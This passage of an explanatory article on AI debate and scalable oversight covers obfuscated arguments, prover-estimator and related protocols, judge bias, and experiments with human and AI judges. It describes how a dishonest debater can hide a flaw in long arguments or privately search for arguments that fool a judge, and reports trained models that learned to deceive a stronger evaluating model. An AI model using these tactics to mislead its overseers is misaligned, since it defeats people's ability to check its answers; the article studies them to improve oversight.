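| 4 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

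In each round, the judge checks only that Alice's two counts add up to the count she is defending. At the end, the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If the debate covered all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, it would take 100 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 2⁵⁰ steps, or a quadrillion.

Bob could do this because he knew the true count for every range. The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so he always knows these counts. Suppose instead that Bob knows only that Alice's total is wrong and has to guess which half contains the error. If he picks the half she counted correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. When exactly one half is false in each round, Bob's chance of guessing right every time is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, over four rounds. Over 100 rounds it is effectively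 zero, so the halving that saves the judge so much work also makes an honest debater who has to guess almost certain to lose.

Irving and colleagues' example of a very long mathematical proof depends on the same knowledge. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the debate continues until the judge can check a single inference. By naming the first mistake, the debater accepts everything before it and cannot switch to another lemma later. A debater who knows that the theorem is false, but not which lemma fails, cannot name the first mistake.

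Halving can also fail when no single step is wrong. Suppose Alice simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and reports 100 heads. Each toss is plausible, so Bob has no false step to dispute, even though the chance of 100 heads is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their method covers only simulations without randomness, and left open the question of a natural protocol for random ones.

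### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that people used arguments like these in the OpenAI physics debates mentioned earlier. The judges were paid online workers. The researchers wanted judges who could follow an argument but could not solve the problem themselves, so they required them to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

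The researchers kept changing the rules as the dishonest debaters found ways to cheat. Barnes told Filan that in a problem about melting icebergs, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice alone and sometimes the ice with the air bubble inside it. The researchers responded by adding a kind of cross-examination. The opponent could ask what a word had meant when the debater first used it, and a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point had to answer. They also let debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to examine next. An honest debater who knew where the flaw was could regain those points by exposing it.

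These rules did not help when the honest debater didn't know where the flaw was. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. Standard tests quickly show that it has factors, but finding them is too hard in practice. A liar who wants to deny that it has any can choose a number *X* and make two claims:

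1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. If the honest debater guesses, the liar can split the remaining range again.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They also give a recipe for defending any false claim *F*. The liar chooses statements *A*, *B* and *C*, each of which seems about as likely to be true as false. Writing → for "implies", the liar first argues that *A* is true and that *A* → *F*, then supports each of these with two further claims:

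- for *A*: *B* → *A*, and (*B* → *A*) → *A*
- for *A* → *F*: *C* → (*A* → *F*), and (*C* → (*A* → *F*)) → (*A* → *F*)

Exactly one of the four supporting claims is false, and which one depends on the truth of *A*, *B* and *C*.

| *A* | Other statement | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | *C* is true | *C* → (*A* → *F*) |
| True | *C* is false | (*C* → (*A* → *F*)) → (*A* → *F*) |
| False | *B* is true | *B* → *A* |
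| False | *B* is false | (*B* → *A*) → *A* |

If nobody can settle *A*, *B* and *C*, each of the four claims has a 75% chance of being true. The liar can support each claim in the same way with new statements. After five more rounds there are 128 claims, and only one is false.

### What the judge sees

Suppose an argument has one flaw that neither debater can locate, so the judge can only check a step at random. The judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have this flaw.

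| | Six steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one random check finds the flaw | 17% | 1% |
| Probability of a flaw after one check that finds nothing | 45.5% | 49.7% |
| Checks needed for at least a 90% chance of finding the flaw | 6 | 90 |

When the argument has 100 steps, the judge learns almost nothing from one successful check. Even 50 successful checks would only reduce the probability of a flaw from one half to one third. The debaters' statements don't help either, because whether the argument is sound or flawed, one debater says it is reliable and the other says it must contain an error somewhere.

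If the judge refused to believe any long argument, honest debaters would often lose too. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts rely on concepts and intuitions that let them skip many steps. To convince a layperson, they have to justify those intuitions or spell out the skipped steps. An honest physicist's explanation may therefore be as long as the liar's and depend just as much on every step being right. An expert may sense from experience with many similar problems that the liar's approach is needlessly complicated, but that experience is hard to present as evidence in a debate.

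Irving and colleagues suggested rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. In a board game with a limit of 100 moves, for example, a player can claim that the game is too long to settle and prove it by avoiding defeat until the limit. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater would have to show that nobody could be expected to find the flaw. But the liar can also claim that a sound argument has a flaw nobody could be expected to find. If the judge accepts both claims, the liar no longer wins, but debate no longer answers these questions.

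The physics debates are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Barnes and Christiano published examples of such arguments and said they could construct one for every physics question they had studied, but they didn't report how often the honest debater won. Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown the problem by experiment, but had invented several arguments and judged from these that someone with practice could produce more. The tactic was less clearly useful in ordinary unstructured debates, because liars could already use vagueness and deliberate misreadings.

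Barnes nevertheless concluded that the problem made debate significantly less powerful than she had hoped. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions for debate to reward the right behaviour.

### How small errors add up in amplification

Iterated amplification has a related problem even when nobody is lying. The supervisor may break a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer reliably, and may not be able to tell that the breakdown is bad without checking the whole tree of subquestions.

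If each of *n* subanswers has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each subanswer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 94% for six subanswers and 53% for 64. A tree that splits every question in two has 64 questions at the bottom after six splits. A debate about that tree follows one path of six choices, while amplification may need all 64 answers to be right. To get all 64 right 94% of the time, the model would need an error rate of about one per 1,000 subanswers.

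These figures assume that every subanswer matters and that errors are independent. If the final answer instead depends on what most of the subanswers indicate, a few errors do no harm. If errors were independent, the supervisor could ask three copies of the model each subquestion and take the majority answer, which would reduce a 1% error rate to about 0.03%. There would then be a 98% chance that all 64 majority answers were right. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

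The algorithmic tasks of 2018 were broken down in ways already known to work. In 2021, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published a more realistic example, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries until one summary covered the whole book. People could evaluate each stage without reading the book. The final summaries were sensible overall, but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

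This shows that a recursive method can produce usable answers to a task too long for the supervisor. We can't tell from it how much of the shortfall came from accumulated errors, because a model might also write a poor summary of a novel it could read in one pass. Mistakes also tend to matter less in a summary than in a proof. One wrong step can ruin a proof, but the summary of a whole book may be no worse if a section summary leaves out a minor character.

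### Writing out the whole argument

One reply to obfuscation is to make the debaters write everything down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give this basic protocol:

1. Alice writes out every step of her solution, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever the solution needs human judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
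3. The judge checks only that step.

Bob can always find an error because a person could judge each step separately and Bob can predict those judgments, so he goes through the steps until he reaches a bad one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the solution. One of their examples is a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. With this protocol, a person could supervise a long draft by reading a few sentences of it.

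The method assumes that the full argument, broken into steps a person can judge, is short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about this work, explains why this is a serious limit. During training, a model may learn shortcuts that solve a problem in a few steps that no person could judge. If a solution takes 1,000 such steps, and each would take another 1,000 to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps.

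If Alice listed the first 1,000 steps and expanded only the one that Bob disputes, she would write 2,000 steps instead of a million, but this could make obfuscation possible again. The model's own steps may include claims that neither debater can check, such as that a number has no factor in a certain range. Bob may then know that one of the 1,000 claims is false without knowing which.

The post suggests a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. He secretly multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice to factor the result. If the copy can't, Alice probably couldn't have checked her original claims either. This works only for problems Bob can generate along with a solution. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function (a scrambling function that is hard to reverse), where producing even one solved example is too hard. The new problem also has to look like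 the ones that come up in the debate, or Alice could admit she can't solve Bob's problem and keep bluffing about her own.

### Asking for probabilities

Another protocol no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed with Piliouras in 2025, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the current version, it works roughly as follows:

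1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is, which also gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. They continue with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the last round, Alice's reward is

*s*(*v* − *p*),

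where *p* is Bob's probability and *v* is 1 if the person accepts the subclaim and 0 if not. The value of *s* is 1 if Alice said that *p* was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. In earlier rounds, they compare Bob's probability for the current claim with what his probabilities for its subclaims imply.

Suppose a person could judge each of the liar's four claims from the logic recipe. Bob doesn't know which one is false, so he gives each a probability of 75% and says that exactly one is false. This is consistent with his view that *F* is false. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, so on average she gains nothing. To do better she would have to know which claim is false, but because of the obfuscation she doesn't know either.

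Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. An honest Bob can choose probabilities that Alice cannot reliably improve on, and if she makes only a few subclaims at a time, he needs an amount of computation comparable to hers. Their upper bound on his computation grows with *q* × 8^*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims she makes at a time. Going from three subclaims to ten raises the bound by a factor of about seven million.

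### Why fragile arguments lose

Under these rules, a dishonest Bob can cast doubt on an honest Alice's true conclusion. Suppose the conclusion depends on 100 subclaims that must all be right. Bob can say that exactly one of them is wrong and give each a 99% chance of being true. Alice knows they are all true, but Bob's probability for any one of them is only one percentage point too low, so she gains very little by correcting it.

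Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest Alice a reward only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if its conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. A lower *ρ* means a more robust argument. If all 100 subclaims must hold, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be false.

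They contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug support it. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, and *ρ* is only 4. The guaranteed reward for an honest Alice is

1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹,

where *d* is the depth of the breakdown. With three levels, this is 1/256 for *ρ* = 4 and one in a hundred million for *ρ* = 100. Even if the theory holds exactly, a reward that small would be very hard for a training algorithm to detect.

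The protocol thus protects against false arguments but also rejects some true ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post introducing the method, that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. An honest Bob can beat a false argument on average whether or not it is stable. They also prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. It isn't clear how often that is the case, or whether a judge can recognise it, since three studies that agree may all have used the same faulty data.

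Barnes commented on the post that the technical work impressed her but should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as distinguishing honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not solve it. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have made their arguments more stable with independent lines of evidence.

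The first version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

### Objecting to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob may then object that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and he wins immediately if he can show this. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

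Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, when most of the 99 do not. At most 49 papers can support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support her claim, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 support her, being wrong about a single paper is enough to make her wrong about the majority, and a random choice might find that paper only 2% of the time. The protocol lets Bob reject the second argument as too fragile.

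Over *d* levels, the chance of reaching a false claim that a person can judge is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With three levels and *ρ* = 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give Bob a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once. A full three-level tree with 99 subclaims at each split would have about 970,000 claims at the bottom.

Li and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate provides. In their protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and he wins only on average over many questions.

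They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, so that debaters and judges can ask for a person's verdict but cannot use any knowledge of how people reach verdicts. Any such protocol must ask for at least on the order of *ρ*ᵈ verdicts to find a false subclaim reliably. For an argument in which 100 subclaims must all be right, *ρ* is still 100, so better rules of this kind cannot remove the difficulty. Progress on such arguments would require breaking them up differently or knowing something about how human judgment works.

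| Protocol | How a lie loses | What the honest side needs |
|---|---|---|
| Original recursive debate | Bob finds the false half in each round | Bob can always locate the error |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Bob searches the full list of steps | The whole argument is short enough to write out |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice cannot improve on Bob's probabilities | A true claim has a stable argument, and Alice can answer every subclaim |
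| Protocol by Li and colleagues | Bob shows that the argument is fragile or samples a false subclaim | A true claim has a stable argument |

### A first attempt at training

A proof that honesty wins when both players choose good strategies doesn't show that a model will learn such strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using questions from QuALITY. Two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, played prover and estimator, and the estimator could read the passage. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge and decided whether the final subclaims were true.

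In each training round, the estimator learned to reduce its Brier score,

(*y* − *p*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, and *p* is the estimator's probability. An estimator that always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores zero. Every fifth round, the prover also trained, with rewards for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

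Neither model improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without rising, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. In a published debate from a 3B version of the model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%. Runs with 3B and 8B models also showed no clear progress. Guan and Hou found that each of the theory's main assumptions failed in practice.

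| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | Its errors varied widely and did not fall consistently |
| Arguments break up in a stable way | Subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| Players find good responses to each other | The prover hardly changed during training |
| Judgments of the final subclaims are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

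Guan and Hou's results don't establish their claim that this failure was structural and not merely a matter of scale. They list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. With at most 100 rounds of training, the prover in the main run had about 20 updates, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Because the prover barely changed, the run can't show where the protocol's incentives would lead.

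The experiment also did not test obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the debate trees shallow to save computation, and they had no set of arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They found instead that the models could not break up a claim sensibly, which a model must do before anyone can test whether its breakdowns are honest.

### Depth remains untested

Several of the experiments described here varied the length of the debate, but none varied the length of the argument being debated. The digit game compared four pixels with six, the reading studies compared different numbers of rounds, and Google DeepMind's study added a rebuttal. More rounds give debaters more chances to discuss the same claim, but they don't test what happens when a conclusion depends on 100 steps and the honest debater can't locate the error.

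The inflation caused by short arguments has therefore not been measured. Obfuscation is a reason to expect some inflation, since a flaw is much easier to find in a six-step argument than in a hundred-step one. The amount depends on how often an honest debater could replace a long, fragile argument with a stable one, and on how often models trained to win would discover obfuscation for themselves. No experiment described here has measured either. Irving wrote in reply to Barnes that the experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem".

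## What happens when the judge is biased?

The protocols for long arguments all end with a person judging one small claim, and their guarantees depend on that person usually judging it correctly. Most toy experiments gave judges little reason to get it wrong. Judges had no preference about whether an unseen digit was a 5, and no prior opinion of the characters in an obscure story. On more important questions, supervisors often hold views before the debate starts, some of them false.

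### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

A judge's errors are random if they vary from one attempt to the next, for instance because the judge was tired or misread a line. They are systematic if the judge gets the same question wrong every time. Suppose each of nine judges has a 70% chance of being right about any question, independently of the others. The majority will be right 90% of the time, and with 25 judges it will be right 98% of the time. But if the judges share a misconception, so that they are all right on the same 70% of questions and wrong on the rest, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, however many judges vote.

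Voting can even reduce accuracy. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right on a question, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

When a model is trained on thousands of a judge's verdicts, random errors push it in no particular direction and mainly slow its learning, while a systematic error pushes it the same way each time. Judges' errors are often lopsided. Elasky and colleagues looked at 20 combinations of models, task and debate format, and in 14 of them at least 70% of the judge's errors were acceptances of wrong solutions.

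### How a debater can search for the judge's mistakes

Average accuracy describes how a judge copes with arguments that come up by chance, but a debater trained to win chooses its arguments. Suppose that 5% of the arguments for a wrong answer would fool the judge. Anyone who tested the judge on a random sample of them would report 95% accuracy. A debater that can privately try 50 independent arguments on the judge, or on a good imitation of the judge, finds at least one that works with probability

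1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The table gives the same probability for other judges and other numbers of attempts.

| Share of arguments that fool the judge | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 56% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 5% | 63% |

These numbers of attempts are realistic. Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote sixteen drafts of each argument, and the liar in the digit game ran 10,000 trials before every move. Kovařík and Carey proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, a measure that accounts for this kind of search.

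In the digit game, Irving and colleagues found that successful lies were concentrated on false claims of 8 or 9, while the judge's errors on random pixels were scattered over many pairs of digits. The experimenters therefore could not have predicted from the errors on random pixels which mistakes a liar would find and exploit.

The calculation leaves out the opponent's rebuttal. If an honest reply defeats four out of five of the misleading arguments that would otherwise fool the judge, the share that succeed drops from 5% to 1%, and the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds drops from 92% to 39%. The liar can respond by searching for arguments that survive the reply, which is easier if the opponent is a copy of itself. The honest debater can also search for the clearest way to present the truth. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a rebuttal made the weakened judge more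 reliable.

The 50 arguments must also be independent. Fifty rewordings of one argument would probably succeed or fail together, so the liar's chance might be little better than 5%.

### Opening with a falsehood the judge already believes

In 2018, Irving and colleagues described a simpler way to exploit a judge, which needs no search. A debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The opponent may have a sound refutation that rests on premises both debaters accept but the judge does not. Because a debate follows a single line of argument, the debaters may never establish those premises.

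Belief bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by whether the conclusion follows. For example, it is easy to accept the argument that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. The argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers because they need water too.

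The PSPACE proof assumes a judge who never makes mistakes, so it does not show that debate works with a biased one. Irving and colleagues took the proof to suggest that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They did not know whether people are above that level. In case people are not, they suggested taking a majority vote, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, or finding out which questions people cannot judge reliably. Instructions might help too, since people score better on some science tests when the wording directs them to what is known rather than what they believe.

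They also expected strong debaters to influence the judge's bias directly. That would favour honesty if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and lying otherwise. To test this, they proposed choosing topics on which people's unaided answers are biased, then checking whether extra steps of debate reduce the bias. Two later studies come close to this experiment.

### Judges with firm views about COVID-19

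In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true or false. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks do. Even someone with sound general views about masks might misjudge it.

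Each judge first recorded a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 100. In a debate session, two copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources then argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them. The consultancy sessions used only one copy of GPT-4o. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows judge accuracy before and after the sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
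|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy over consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the second difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy is larger for mainstream judges because consultants misled them more. Mainstream judges kept a correct first answer only 39.5% of the time when a consultant argued against it, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

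The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so the sceptics' general outlook had not made them much worse at judging these claims. Comparing the groups is therefore a weak test of belief bias. A better test is to compare the confident and doubtful judges among those who were initially wrong.

| Judge's first answer | Initial confidence | Changed by debate | Changed by consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
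| Wrong | Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Wrong | Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% |
| Right | Low (0–40) | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Right | Strong (70–100) | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected most of the doubtful ones but only a third of the confident ones. This suggests that experiments inflate debate's benefit when they use questions on which judges have no opinion. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment didn't set how confident the judges were, and the confident errors may have involved harder claims. Debate was much better than consultancy at preserving correct answers, but no better at correcting judges who were confident and wrong. It may have been worse at this, though the difference could be due to chance.

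### Choosing judges who hold false beliefs

Carro and colleagues controlled beliefs more deliberately in their 2026 study of little-known technologies. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and tied each pair to a general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also accept a false statement that US policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. In each condition, about half of the participants held the true general belief and half held the false one. Each person judged a pair, read one debate and judged again.

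The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% depends on this selection. So many participants held a false belief that the group began below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only persuaded everyone to abandon their opinion and guess, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain. The consultancy group started at 51.3%, so it could not have gained anything that way, and it finished at 48.8%.

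After the debate, 53 of 92 people (57.6%) answered correctly. The 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The study therefore gives better evidence that debate weakened false beliefs than that it left people more accurate than guessing.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* draws a contrast between human and AI judges that also depends on each judge's starting point. The AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly. To imitate biased judges, Carro and colleagues added a true or false general belief to some of the AI judges' prompts.

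| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, about half with a false belief | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no assigned belief | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2, false belief | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no assigned belief | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no assigned belief | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |
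| Gemma 3 4B, no assigned belief | 72.3% | 47.5% |

When assigned no belief, the three larger models ended up far more accurate than people but had little room to improve. Debate most clearly misled the small Gemma judge. When assigned a false belief, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after reading a debate, as expected from belief bias, while Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its errors.

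A judge may not treat an assigned belief like a real one. The prompt told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the conflicting instructions could explain some of the results.

They also tried some of the remedies from 2018. Combining people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. People who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone, but only about 28% of verdicts reached that level.

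For AI judges, the make-up of the panel mattered more than its size. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges with the true belief gave up the right answer in 16.5% of cases, while outvoted judges with the false belief switched to the right answer in only 8.6%. In panels of different models, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had a greater variety of assigned personas, so the different models may not fully explain the change.

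### Can style alone change a verdict?

A judge with no opinion about a question may still have habits that a debater can exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these habits with debates about detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon or logical fallacies, or anchor the judge to an early piece of information. They rewrote the correct side's speeches in some debates and the incorrect side's in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

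The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Liu and colleagues conclude that style can influence judges even when the other side has a chance to respond, but their debates don't quite test this because they reused the opponent's speeches from the original debate. The opponent never replied to the rewritten version or pointed out a fallacy in it. An opponent who could do so might have removed some of the effect.

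The researchers also tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges. They kept it only if it moved at least one judge in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Otherwise, they generated a new version. This is a small version of the private search described earlier, and a debater trained to win would also select its speeches. Because the researchers selected the speeches this way, the 8.6 points don't apply to jargon or long-windedness in general.

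Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. People were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the difference could have arisen because some stories were easier to judge than others.

Some judges noticed the manipulation, and those who correctly identified the rewritten side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But judges named the side they thought was rewritten after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

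### What a trained model inherits from its judge

During training, a judge's error can affect the model's answers to questions the judge never sees. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs that did not use debate. Small models answered factual questions or said "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

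Judging errors on individual answers had little effect on other questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

A judge's doubts about a whole category spread much further. In one case, twelve of the model's answers to the 750 training questions correctly named the capital of a former state, and the judge rejected eleven of them. It was 96% sure that Rome had been the capital of the Roman Republic, but Yue and Vance had set it to accept only answers it was more than 98% sure of, so that the model would learn to admit ignorance. After training, the model said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the other former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked that reply, it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

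Those eleven verdicts add only about 1.5 percentage points to the judge's error rate on the training questions. The problem was not visible in the trained model's overall accuracy or refusal rate either. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance used a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only the twelve verdicts by hand. The refusal rate for former capitals rose from 5% when the grader accepted all twelve to 90% when it rejected them.

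A majority vote of five AI judges didn't help, because all five had the same doubt. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models trained on its verdicts lost 85% and 95% of the category. The experiment had no opponent arguing for Rome, who might have changed some of the verdicts.

Researchers sometimes use a stronger judge to check what a model has learned from a weaker one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that this check can fail too. They trained small judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models to earn high scores from the small judges. Some of the small judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately.

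With judges that scored immediately, the trained models' rewards kept rising while the larger model's ratings of their answers began to fall, which exposed the judge hacking. With reasoning judges, the larger model's ratings rose too, but because the trained models had learned to deceive it. Their answers also deceived GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, on a popular benchmark. The two kinds of judge had differed much less in how well they agreed with the larger model on a fixed set of examples, a test that could not predict what a model would learn by exploiting the judges.

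### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In an online comment, Irving explained why better debate training cannot fix a systematic bias. Debate is a faster way to evaluate a much larger computation in which people would answer every subquestion. If people are consistently wrong, the full computation can give a harmful answer, and a perfectly trained debate would reproduce it. His example was automated safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new schemes. Such research may also require a judge to weigh evidence that shares the same flaw. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, an online post, argues that debate has no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

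Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial remedy. Alice argues that a claim is true, Bob argues that it is false, and people are wrong about at most a small share *ε* of questions, though nobody knows which. The rules are as follows:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark no more than a share *ε* of all questions.
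2. When the debate puts one of the marked questions to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
3. Alice has to win despite these changes.

Suppose *ε* is 1% and there are 10,000 equally likely questions, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's claim depends on one answer, Bob overrules it and she loses even if she is right. If 500 separate answers support her, Bob can change only 100 of them, and a large majority still supports her. Alice can therefore win if and only if she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size, provided both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving thinks something similar may hold for debaters with limited computing power but is not confident.

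The remedy also depends on which questions we use to measure how often people are wrong. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. Bob's rule would be too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob that decides separately for each question whether to reject it. That copy might have to work out a great deal in advance.

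One reader asked how anyone could measure *ε* on questions with no known answers. Someone replied that larger expert teams could spend more time on some of the questions. Their other suggestion, which they admitted "isn't amazing", was to raise *ε* until the method stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. The reader also pointed out that very few human answers may be relevant to a given question, in which case Bob can reject all of them. Like the stability requirement in the previous section, the remedy makes lying harder but also rejects some true claims.

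### Can a language model stand in for a person?

All the debate-training studies described earlier used AI judges, because training needs far more verdicts than people can give. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that people judged more accurately than AI models under every protocol they tried. In the COVID-19 study, people and GPT-4o were about equally accurate after debates (70.1% and 69.8%).

GPT-4o and the human judges were equally accurate but often made different errors. They reached the same verdict on only 67.9% of the claims. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 58% of the time if their errors were unrelated, and nearly always if their errors were almost identical. The actual figure is about a quarter of the way from 58% to near-total agreement.

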